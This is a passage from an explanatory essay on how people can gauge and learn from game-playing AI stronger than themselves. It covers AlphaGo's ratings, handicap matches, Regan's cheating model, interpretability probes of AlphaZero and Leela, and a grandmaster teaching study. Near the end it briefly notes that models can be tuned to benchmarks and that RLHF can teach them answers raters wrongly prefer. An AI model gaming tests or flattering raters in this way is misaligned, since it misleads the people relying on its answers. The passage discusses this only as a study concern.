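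AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, which suggests an 80% win rate, or a rating gap of about 240 points. But if the two were equally strong, AlphaGo would still win at least four of five games 19% of the time. The 95% range for its true win rate against Lee runs from 28% to 99.5%, so its rating could have been anywhere from 160 points below Lee's to 900 above.

Long winning streaks leave a different gap in the evidence. Around New Year 2017 an improved AlphaGo, playing online under the names Magist and Master, won 60 fast games out of 60 against a field that included most of the world's best professionals. These are the chances of such a streak for different true win rates:

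| True win rate | Elo gap | Chance of winning 60 out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 400 | 0.3% |
| 95% | 510 | 5% |
| 99% | 800 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 94% |
| 99.99% | 1,600 | 99% |

Master's streak of 60 wins practically rules out a win rate of 91% and makes one below 95% unlikely, so Master was probably at least 510 points stronger than its opponents at that speed of play. But the streak is little help in telling a lead of 800 points from one of 1,600, because a program with either lead would often win all 60 games.

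Judging only by the margins of the counted games, an observer would have thought Master slightly better than a top professional. *AlphaGo*, an online collection of the game records, lists 45 resignations, one loss on time and 14 games that went to a count. Master won those 14 games by 3.3 points on average, and twice by half a point.

### A chain of stronger opponents

Once a program wins every game against people, only a stronger opponent can show how good it is. Rating differences add up along a chain of opponents. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B is rated 400 above C, each gap implies odds of 10 to 1. A should then beat C with odds of 100 to 1, or 99% of the time, even if A and C never meet.

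Silver and colleagues rated four versions of AlphaGo this way, in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Version | Rating | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beating Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beating Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Winning 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Learning without human games |

Zero is rated 327 points above Master, so it should win 87% of their games. In a separate 100-game match, with two hours per player, it won 89. Master is rated 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee, so the Lee version should win about one game in 630 against it. An earlier, smaller Zero, after three days of training, beat the Lee version 100–0 under the time limits used in Seoul. By the same reasoning as for the 60 games, that result alone shows a gap of at least 600 points.

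The program whose moves baffled professionals in 2016 was far from perfect play, and within two years another program could beat it every time. Nobody had to understand either program's moves to find this out.

The chain can overstate strength, though. Silver and colleagues say that without some results against people, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". They don't explain the bias in detail, but one likely cause is that a version trained against its predecessor may get good at beating that predecessor in particular. If ten versions in a row each win 64% of their games against the one before, the last will be rated 1,000 points above the start of the chain, even if some of that improvement would be no use against anyone else.

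To correct for this, the team fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and some older programs at their earlier values and included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee. AlphaGo's ratings are therefore linked to human ones largely through ten games. If those games made AlphaGo look 200 points too strong, the other versions would also be rated about 200 points too high relative to people, but the gaps between them would hardly change.

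A rating also works only if players can be ranked on a single scale, which is false for a program like the adversary that beats KataGo but loses to beginners. The rating describes how a player does against the opponents in its pool, so adding an opponent with an unusual style could change it.

### Giving a head start

A handicap shows surplus strength more directly, by making the stronger player use it. Without a handicap, the surplus can be lost, as it was in a May 2017 game between AlphaGo and a team of five leading Chinese professionals. Near the end, the losing team tried a trick to gain a point or two. According to the *AlphaGo* collection, the program gave them much more than that, because it was so far ahead that the points made no difference. If AlphaGo had started with a large handicap against it, it would have needed those points.

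Handicaps also make each game more informative, and the best handicap gives each side an even chance of winning. The uncertainty in an estimated rating gap is proportional to 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of games and *p* the win rate. For evenly matched players, the typical error after 100 games is about 35 points either way. If one side wins 99% of the time, the same precision takes about 2,500 games.

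DeepMind gave AlphaGo's opponents a handicap in 2015 because they were too weak. In ordinary games, AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 out of 495 against the other leading programs, which gave little information about how those programs compared. Silver (2016) reports that when its opponents started with four free stones, AlphaGo still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. The handicap games therefore ranked three programs that ordinary games had barely distinguished.

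Matches with professionals show the size of the head start changing over time. computer-go.info, a website that lists matches between people and programs up to 2017, has the first four results in this table:

| Year | Head start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Catalin Taranu (5 dan) gave MoGoTW seven stones | Program won |
| 2012 | Takemiya Masaki (9 dan) gave Zen four stones | Program won |
| March 2016 | Kobayashi Koichi (9 dan) gave Zen three stones | Program won |
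| July 2016 | Cho Hye-yeon (9 dan) gave Zen two stones | Program won |
| 2018 | Fine Art gave professionals two stones | Program won 30 of 34 games |
| 2019 | HanDol gave Lee Sedol two stones | One win each |
| 2026 | KataGo gave Shin Jinseo two stones | Shin won two games out of three |

The top rows are single games, and other professionals beat the same programs at similar handicaps. But the trend is clear. Professionals used to give stones to programs, and by 2018 programs were giving stones to professionals.

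The International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap* reports that Fine Art, made by the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie in 77 moves. Fine Art scored 30 out of 34, so two stones were far too few to make its games with professionals even. Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, wrote after that match that Master had beaten him in slow games even when he had a four-stone handicap.

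In the latest match, in July 2026, Shin, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Go Magic, 2026) says the organisers gave Shin two stones and a time advantage so that both sides had roughly equal chances. The newsletter Live in the Future puts the head start at 18 to 18.5 points, and says that Shin had five hours per game while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin won the final game by 11.5 points, according to *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*. If the head start was worth 18 to 18.5 points, KataGo made up 6.5 to 7 of them in that game.

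Three games give little evidence of how close to even the terms were. A player who wins two out of three could have a true win rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%. The time limits make the result even harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many stones five hours against 20 seconds is worth, or how KataGo would have played with more time.

The size of a two-stone handicap varies between matches, depending on the compensation White receives. The usual compensation of six or seven points makes up for being half a turn behind, so a whole extra turn is worth about 13 or 14 points. Two stones with no compensation give Black about 20 points. In 2018 Li Qincheng, a Chinese professional, beat Fine Art with two stones, but a contributor to the forum thread *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018) noticed that Black also seemed to be giving White the usual 7.5 points. That would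 have cut his head start to around 13.

Another problem with handicaps is that playing well from behind is a separate skill. A program that has practised only even games against itself seldom sees a board where it starts 20 points down. This problem appeared in December 2019, when Lee played three farewell games against the South Korean program HanDol. HanDol had beaten five of the country's best players that January, according to The Korea Times (2021). But in the first game, in which Lee took two stones, it made an early mistake and lost after 92 moves. CGTN's *Go master Lee Se-dol beats AI player HanDol* (2019) reports that Lee won so easily that he questioned the program's quality.

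The American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020) reports that HanDol then won an even game and the final game, in which Lee again took two stones. According to an interview summary in the thread *Lee Sedol v HanDol* (2019), Lee still found it hard to accept that HanDol was strong at handicap Go in particular, and thought some of his junior colleagues could have won the game he lost. He may have been right, since a program can be far better than any human in even games but only a little better at giving stones.

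A person can also learn a program's weaknesses, and then the handicap measures the person's knowledge of them. In 1995 two of three trainee professionals lost to a program called HandTalk after giving it 13 stones. They had played it only once before. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur many ranks weaker than they were, gave HandTalk 20 stones and won. He had spent many games studying its mistakes. He was playing the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but according to computer-go.info his study probably mattered more, and such study can be worth an estimated nine stones or more. The British Go Journal describes a similar case from 1994, when the winner of a world championship for programs lost all three games to young human players despite a 15-stone start.

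A better design adjusts the handicap after each game according to who won. Lian Xiao, a Chinese 7 dan, played the program DolBaram this way in November 2015, with the handicap changing by one stone each time. He won when giving four and five stones and lost when giving six. Three games are few, but over enough games the handicap settles near the point where the two sides are even. In a forum post about a similar event planned for April 2026, xela, in *Code Name*, expected professionals to start with three or four stones against current programs, based on games against KataGo in 2024. That would be hard to reconcile with Shin's win at a two-stone handicap, unless his extra time or his strength made up the difference.

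In chess, handicaps, which players call odds, can reveal differences in strength that draws hide. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so two very strong players draw most of their games even when one is better. If the better player starts without one of its pieces, the difference shows in the results. Volunteers have trained versions of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero to start games without a knight, a rook or even the queen, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast online games after starting without a knight.

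They needed special training for the same reason that HanDol struggled. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will reply about as well as it would itself. Without a queen, it rates every move as hopeless and does not favour the one most likely to confuse a human. A club player who can sometimes beat a top engine at queen odds would lose comfortably to a grandmaster who gave the same odds. Odds results therefore depend on both how well the program plays chess and how well it exploits weaker opponents. Fast games also favour the machine.

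### Grading moves with a trusted judge

Goldman adds that once a novice has established from a track record that somebody is an expert, the novice can ask that person to assess others. Chess engines earned their reputation by winning, so researchers can now use them to judge players by grading their moves.

Guid and Bratko used a modest engine to rank the world champions. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, extended the idea by turning move quality into a rating. In his lecture slides *Doing Science Faithfully* (Regan, 2026), he recalls resisting requests to work on computer chess until a player's team accused an opponent of cheating at the 2006 World Championship.

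Regan's model, which he developed with Guy Haworth, starts from an engine's evaluation of every legal move. If a player chooses the best move with probability *p*₀, the probability of choosing one that is worse by *δ* pawns is

*p*₀^(e^((*δ*/*s*)^*c*)).

The number *s* describes how sensitive the player is to small differences between moves, and *c* describes how reliably the player avoids big mistakes. If a position has only two sensible moves, one of them a tenth of a pawn worse, and *c* is 0.5, a player with *s* = 0.10 finds the better move about 67% of the time, and a more discerning player with *s* = 0.05 finds it about 73% of the time. Regan fits *s* and *c* to the games of players whose ratings are known. He can then fit them to a new set of games and find the rating that normally goes with such moves.

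Moves provide more data than results, because one game gives one result but perhaps 30 positions to grade. This makes the method useful for catching cheats. Suppose the model expects an honest player of a certain rating to pick the engine's favourite move in 165 out of 300 positions. Chance would typically shift that count by about 9 either way. If the player picks it 200 times, the excess is four times the usual variation, which would happen to an honest player about once in 40,000 attempts. It would still be wrong to convict on that alone after checking 40,000 players, since about one honest player in a group that size would be expected to score that high by chance.

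Like Guid and Bratko's scores, a rating built this way has a ceiling near the judge's level, so the method needs a judge that is better than the players. No such judge existed for AlphaGo in March 2016, because the best judges available were professionals, who were weaker than AlphaGo.

The link between good moves and good results also comes from human games, and may not hold for machines. AlphaGo gave away points when it was winning, so a judge that valued points would have marked it down for those moves, and might have rated it below a human who played the endgame accurately and lost.

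### Looking for contradictions

People can sometimes find a mistake without knowing the right answer, because if two answers can't both be right, at least one is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this to test systems whose answers nobody can grade, by looking for answers that break a simple rule people can understand.

In chess, swapping the colours and reflecting the board gives the same position from the other player's side, so an engine should evaluate both alike. Fluri and colleagues found an engine that gave opposite assessments of equivalent boards. They also asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to forecast sports records, and some of its forecasts had a record improving and then getting worse, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to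 the defendant's criminal history.

Such a contradiction can give a minimum size for the error. If an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and 40% in an equivalent one, the two estimates are off by at least 15 percentage points on average, whatever the true value is. A person who knows only the rules of chess can work this out.

Predictions can also contradict each other over time. In one of the adversarial games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning fell from 91% to below 1% within two moves. Someone who doesn't understand the moves can still see that the 91% was wrong, because KataGo chose its own move in between, and a player in a winning position can always choose a move that keeps the win.

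Passing these tests means much less than failing them. A program that gives every position a 50% chance of winning never contradicts itself, but its evaluations are useless. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on rotated and reflected copies of its games, and a program trained that way will probably also evaluate a position and its mirror image similarly, even when both evaluations are wrong. The tests also don't measure strength, because a superhuman engine and a poor one can both contradict themselves, and the number of contradictions found depends on how hard someone looks.

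### Perfect play that nobody can follow

When only a few chess pieces remain, a computer can list every possible position and work backwards from the checkmates. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. The resulting endgame tablebase gives the outcome of every position under perfect play and the number of moves needed to win. Complete tablebases exist for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

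Some of the wins in the tablebase take more than 500 moves, and for long stretches a grandmaster can't tell what the winning side is trying to do or whether it is making progress. Yet the tablebase is easier to check than AlphaGo's play, because each entry has to agree only with the entries one move away. Anyone with a computer and the rules can confirm that a move is best without understanding why. A player using the tablebase would beat any grandmaster from these winning positions, and the grandmaster could be certain of that in advance.

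A tablebase can also grade other players exactly, however strong they are, as the solver did for KataGo's Go endgames. But it covers only positions with very few pieces, and a player who is perfect in those positions may be ordinary in others.

The table also doesn't show who would win most often against real opponents. It rates moves by the result they guarantee against a perfect opponent, so in a drawn position it counts every move that keeps the draw as equally good. A player who chose among those moves at random could draw with a beginner, while a strong grandmaster would choose moves that are hard to answer and usually win.

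People have tested themselves against these tables since the 1970s, when Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built one for king and queen against king and rook. Textbooks called this a routine win for the queen, and the table showed it should never take more than 31 moves to mate or capture the rook. The American grandmaster Walter Browne bet he could beat the computer's defence within the 50 moves the rules allow. The computer defended in ways no textbook had recommended, and he ran out of moves. Browne studied the ending, then tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

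## Can people be taught to see what a stronger machine sees?

Walter Browne had to study before he could beat Ken Thompson's endgame table, which could show him the best move in any position but not explain it. Donald Michie, who studied machine learning in Edinburgh, opened his essay *Human Window on the World* (1985) with Thompson's program. He called it the ultimate in "hammer and tongs" methods because it looks up a stored answer for each of the four million positions of king and queen against king and rook.

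A person who spent ten seconds on each position would need about 15 months, without sleep, to go through the table once. Calculating everything afresh is no easier, because if each side has about 20 legal moves, there are 64 million ways to play the next three moves by each side, and some wins in this ending take far longer. People manage by remembering a modest number of patterns and calculating a little way from each. Michie called the range of methods that suit a human mind the "human window". Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, analyse it as a trade-off between time and space, meaning how much a player calculates and how much it stores.

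AlphaGo is outside the window because nobody could memorise the numbers in its networks or follow all the continuations its search simulates. Some of the ideas behind its moves might still fit inside the window, if somebody could extract them and put them in a form people can learn.

### Michie's test

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, wanted machines to store knowledge that their users could understand, as well as knowledge that was more accurate or more efficient to use. In 1988 he set out three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as a written rule. An ultra-strong learner also teaches the rule to a person, who then performs better than someone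 who has studied only the data.

By these criteria AlphaGo is a weak learner, however well it plays. The last criterion also requires a comparison with people who study the positions on their own. People who improve after studying a machine's games have not shown that the machine taught them anything, because they might have improved just as much without it.

Muggleton and colleagues adapted school comprehension tests to measure whether a person had understood a rule. In a school test, a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require a small inference. In their version, people briefly study a short logic program and then answer questions about what follows from it. One example program defines *p1* as the relation of being someone's father or mother. It then defines *p* as holding between X and Y if X has the relation *p1* to some Z, and Z has the relation *p1*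 to Y. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then *p* holds between John and Harry. A reader who sees that *p* means "grandparent" can answer any such question at once. The program's comprehensibility for a group of people is their average accuracy on the questions.

In the first of two sets of experiments, people found a rule harder to understand when it was more complex, and also when it relied on intermediate ideas without meaningful names, such as *p1* in place of "parent". The second used Metagol, a system that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Participants could not work out a relational concept from the examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had Metagol's definition. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand. Similarly, Go experts could all follow AlphaGo's move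 40 in Game 5, though none of them had thought of it.

Metagol has an advantage over AlphaGo for teaching people because it learns short symbolic rules that can be shown to them directly, while a Go network has no such rules to print out.

Explanations can also fail. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), from the same line of research, considers cases where a machine's explanation harms the learner. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later study with nearly the same name as Muggleton's, used language models to put a machine's rules into ordinary words. It found that these explanations were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing what to ask about next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that the way to test an explanation is to see whether people can use it correctly; by that test, even a fluent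 explanation fails if its readers play no better afterward.

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Before teaching people a network's ideas, it helps to know how many of those ideas they already have. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with tree search. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for concepts that chess players would recognise.

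They defined each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position. The simplest formulas give only 1 or 0, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others measure how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. They took some formulas from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 themselves. Then they fed positions from human games into AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For each concept and layer, they looked for a weighted sum of the activations, called a linear probe, that reproduced the formula's answer. They fitted most probes to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others.

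Some concepts are easy to calculate directly from the board, so a successful probe alone is weak evidence that the network has learned them. For comparison, McGrath and colleagues also ran the probes on the raw position and on an untrained network. Many human concepts were much easier to read from the trained network, and they usually became readable after about 32,000 of its million training steps.

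They also tested how well simple concepts predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. When they used only the number of pieces of each type, the implied value of each piece settled near the values in beginners' books by about 128,000 training steps. Material became important to the evaluation first, followed later by king safety and mobility.

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of McGrath's co-authors, studied the same period by looking at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it had learned what pieces were worth, and that the version at 64,000 steps improved mainly in its sense of king safety. His account matches the order found with the probes, so an expert can sometimes tell from the moves what a program has learned. But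 Kramnik had two advantages that the commentators in Seoul lacked. The differences between versions were large (the 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the earlier one), and he already had the ideas he was looking for.

A probe shows that information is available in a network, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from AlphaZero's early layers, but the measure had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation. A teacher who relied on the probe alone might teach students about imbalance even though it had little to do with how AlphaZero chose its moves.

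For most concepts, the probes' accuracy also levelled off or fell after about the tenth of 20 layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". McGrath and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation, that the later layers may be selecting a move rather than representing the position. Both explanations could be true, and probes for human concepts can't distinguish between them, because accuracy could fall in either case.

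### Finding the reason for one move

A student can know that a network represents king safety without knowing why it played a particular move. In chess, the reason for a move is often the moves that follow it. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, then moves a rook across to give checkmate. The knight move looks absurd to a student who has not seen the rook move.

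In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela Chess Zero's network represents such continuations when it picks a move without search. The network handles each of the 64 squares separately, so they could examine what it stores about each one. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version could not.

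For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed a great deal and the weaker network's choice changed very little. They then used a method called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activations on one square with those from the altered position. If Leela's choice changed, it must have depended on information stored on that square.

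In the example, the important square should be the one where the rook will land on White's next turn, although no rook is there yet. On average, replacing the activations of such squares in the tenth layer cut the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing those of the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been altered, would have lowered it only to 37%. A probe could also read White's next move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy. So Leela had computed at least part of the continuation.

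A student could have learned about the rook from any chess engine's main line. The experiment adds evidence that this continuation is one of the causes of Leela's choice, rather than just a plausible explanation added afterwards. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions with a single best line and did not test whether Leela compares several lines. Their method would help less with a quiet move like AlphaGo's move 37, where the benefit might appear in many different ways much later.

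A network can also find a good move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations of each of Leela's layers into a choice of move, as though the network had stopped there. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer chose the right move and the final layer chose a different one. Of these, 87% required a sacrifice, and nearly half ended in checkmate. In 97% of them, the network rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move it chose. When they pushed the activations away from concepts associated with safe play, Leela chose the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

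A student who copied Leela's network would therefore sometimes learn the wrong move when a better one was available inside the network. But a student who always copied a middle layer would do much worse. Sandmann and colleagues rated the full network at 2,268 and the tenth layer at 1,082 in the same tournament, a gap at which the weaker player would score about one point in 900 games. People could benefit from the middle layers only if they knew when to trust them. The full engine, which adds a search, may also correct some of the network's errors before it plays.

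### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

In the studies described so far, the researchers had chosen the concepts to look for or had known the right answer to a puzzle. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and then teach them to some of the best chess players in the world.

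Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can use to solve a task. They represented it as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. McGrath's probes work the same way, but people supplied the concepts. Schut and colleagues had no labels, so they used AlphaZero's search to find the weights.

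From a given position, AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for weights on a layer's activations that gave the chosen line a higher score than a rejected one after every move. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and that after two successive moves the chosen line produces (5, 2, 7) and (6, 2, 8), while the rejected line produces (3, 2, 7) and (3, 4, 8). The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the condition, because 5 is more than 3 and 6 is more than 3. AlphaZero's plan kept whatever the first number measures higher. If a plan works by avoiding something, the chosen line must score lower instead. Layer 19 of the real network has 16,384 activations, so a huge number of weightings would fit any one position. The researchers therefore favoured weightings that were mostly zeros, and added comparisons with rejected lines that branched off later.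 They also skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might have been arbitrary.

The researchers chose starting positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve something the program had learned late. Even so, many of the lists of weights that the method produced were useless or described familiar ideas, so the researchers applied two filters.

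To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since a useful concept should help more than general practice does. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

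The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the same number of human ones, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

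"New" here means poorly represented in a sample of human games, so a grandmaster may already have had an idea that counts as new. Schut and colleagues admit that almost any complex plan resembles something familiar once someone describes it in words, and they chose a numerical test partly to avoid arguing about such resemblances.

The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

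| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

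Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the sample was so small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, so the gain is about seven times its standard error. But that error looks too small. With eight gains, two losses and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error can't be below about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation, which makes the gain less than three times its standard error. A cruder check gives a similar impression: if studying had no effect and each change was equally likely to go up or down, at least eight of the ten changes would be gains about 5% of the time. The grandmasters probably did improve, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

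It is less clear why they improved. By the final stage they had seen a dozen or more positions in which the natural move was wrong. A strong player might learn to distrust the first move that comes to mind and look for something strange, without learning any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that top players look for unobvious ideas anyway. That may be true, but a grandmaster in an ordinary game does not know that the obvious move is probably wrong.

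The grandmasters had no control group, unlike the student networks, some of which practised on random AlphaZero positions. A second group of players could have studied AlphaZero's best lines in positions unrelated to the concepts and then taken the same final test. If their scores had also risen from 25% to 47%, the concepts would have added nothing. Michie's comparison with people who study the data alone has the same purpose. Recruiting a second group this strong would be difficult, but each grandmaster's final test could also have included concepts they had not studied.

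### What the grandmasters thought of the moves

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a normal developing move with the bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where a pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This appears to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, and had the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, White would have been lost. The grandmaster's score on puzzles about this concept rose from none of four to two of four.

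Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the players were surprised to see them combined, and to see AlphaZero give up so much material for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common. They described it as using tactical threats to reach strategic goals, but warned that this might not capture it. So the grandmaster seems to have learned something from the examples that the researchers hadn't put into words.

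The grandmasters mostly liked the ideas, calling them "clever" and "very interesting", but they had reservations. One described a plan as useful but "not natural". Another comment was that a position was "very complicated" and that it was not easy to know what to do. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, also reports that the grandmasters found some positions impractical or uninstructive.

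These complaints don't show that AlphaZero was wrong or that the grandmasters failed to understand. People have limited time and energy, so an easier plan may win more often for them.

Suppose AlphaZero's move gives a player an 80% chance of winning with the right follow-up and 40% otherwise. If the player finds the follow-up only three times in ten, their chance is 52%. Suppose a simpler move gives 65% with the right follow-up, and the player finds it nine times in ten. Their chance is then about 62%. A teacher should probably recommend the simpler move, though a strong engine by itself would recommend the other.

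To do better, the engine needs to estimate what the player will do next. Maia could supply that estimate, because it learned to predict the moves of people at a chosen rating. An engine could then look for moves that are strong when that person plays the moves that follow. Leela does the reverse at queen odds, where it looks for positions that its opponent will mishandle. Maia could also help choose lessons. Schut's filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, but a concept that a half-trained network learns easily might be hard for a person. Maia would be a more natural stand-in for a human student, though it may not learn as a person does.

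### Copying a move and understanding it

A study of four grandmasters can't show whether a whole profession has learned from machines. Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professional Go players made better and more novel decisions after AlphaGo. The players could have understood the program's ideas or just memorised its usual openings, since a memorised good move scores as well as an understood one.

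Comparing play before and after AlphaGo is also difficult because people change how they play even without machines. McGrath and colleagues measured how varied White's first moves were in recorded chess games. Between 1400 and 1800, the first move was about as predictable as a coin that lands heads 94% of the time. By the end of the twentieth century, it was about as varied as an even choice among four moves. Most of this change happened before computers played chess well. Kramnik also helped to popularise the Berlin defence, which many players had thought slightly inferior and which has since become highly fashionable. A rise in new moves after 2016 is therefore more convincing evidence of machine influence if it is sudden and occurs in the types of position where the programs' advice was new.

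The Berlin defence also shows how copying can mislead. DeepMind trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In the opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black can reply with a knight move, which is the Berlin defence, or by pushing the pawn on the left edge one square. Each training run ended with a strong preference, but they didn't agree:

| Training run | Probability of the knight move | Probability of the pawn move |
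|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Many players consider the two replies equally good. Somebody who had access only to the second run might abandon the pawn move, believing they had learned something about chess when they had only copied an accident of training. Comparing several independent runs would reveal this.

The final test in the grandmaster study used positions that the players had not seen, so only memorising the earlier solutions would not have helped them. But a player could still have learned a crude habit, such as putting the bishop where a pawn can attack it, without learning when it works.

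A harder test would use pairs of similar positions, one in which the machine's surprising move is best and one in which a small change makes it bad. The bishop move in the puzzle depends on what the black pawn does, so the second position could be one in which Black can ignore the bishop. Someone who had learned only the move would play it in both. If they played it nine times in ten, they would score 90% on the first position and at most 10% on the second, or at most 50% overall. A player who understood the idea could score 90% on both.

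Jenner and colleagues have already shown how to make such pairs in large numbers. They alter positions in ways that change a strong network's choice but barely affect a weaker one's. With Maia as the weaker program, the pairs would differ in ways that players of a given rating tend to miss. Researchers could test players before and after they studied with a machine, and compare them with players who studied the same positions alone.

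Another way to check whether a player understands a move is to have them play on from it. A memorised line ends when the opponent does something unexpected, and then the player has to know what the move was for. Schut and colleagues suggest letting students try their preferred moves against AlphaZero to see from its replies why those moves fail. This would also help a teacher who does not understand the machine's move. If a student's alternative loses to a reply that both of them can follow, they have found at least one reason for the machine's move without having to read it from the network.

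## Do people misjudge the ability of language models in the same way?

People can see a language model's answer, as they could see AlphaGo's moves, but they may not know enough to judge how good it is. The answer can also be harder to test than a chess move. A chess student who doubts AlphaZero's move can try a different one against it and see what goes wrong, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a contract is safe to sign may not learn for years whether the answer was good.

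Language models are harder to judge than Go programs in one respect. A beginner can check the count at the end of a game of Go, but no single score covers everything people use a language model for, from finding a cat-sitter to proving theorems. A model can be far better than its users at one task and worse at another. Tests with fixed answers help, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl warned in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that developers sometimes tune models to such tests in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use.

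Language models ought to be easier to judge in another respect, because they can explain their answers and AlphaGo could not. But the explanation is also output from the model, which may have reached its answer in some other way. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) therefore distinguishes an explainable model, which gives an account of how it reasoned, from a legible answer, which the reader can check however the model found it.

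People's judgments of chatbots also affect how later models behave. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so if raters make the same mistake often enough, the next model learns to give the answers they wrongly prefer. AlphaGo's training, by contrast, rewarded it for winning games, whatever commentators thought of its moves.

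### What raters reward

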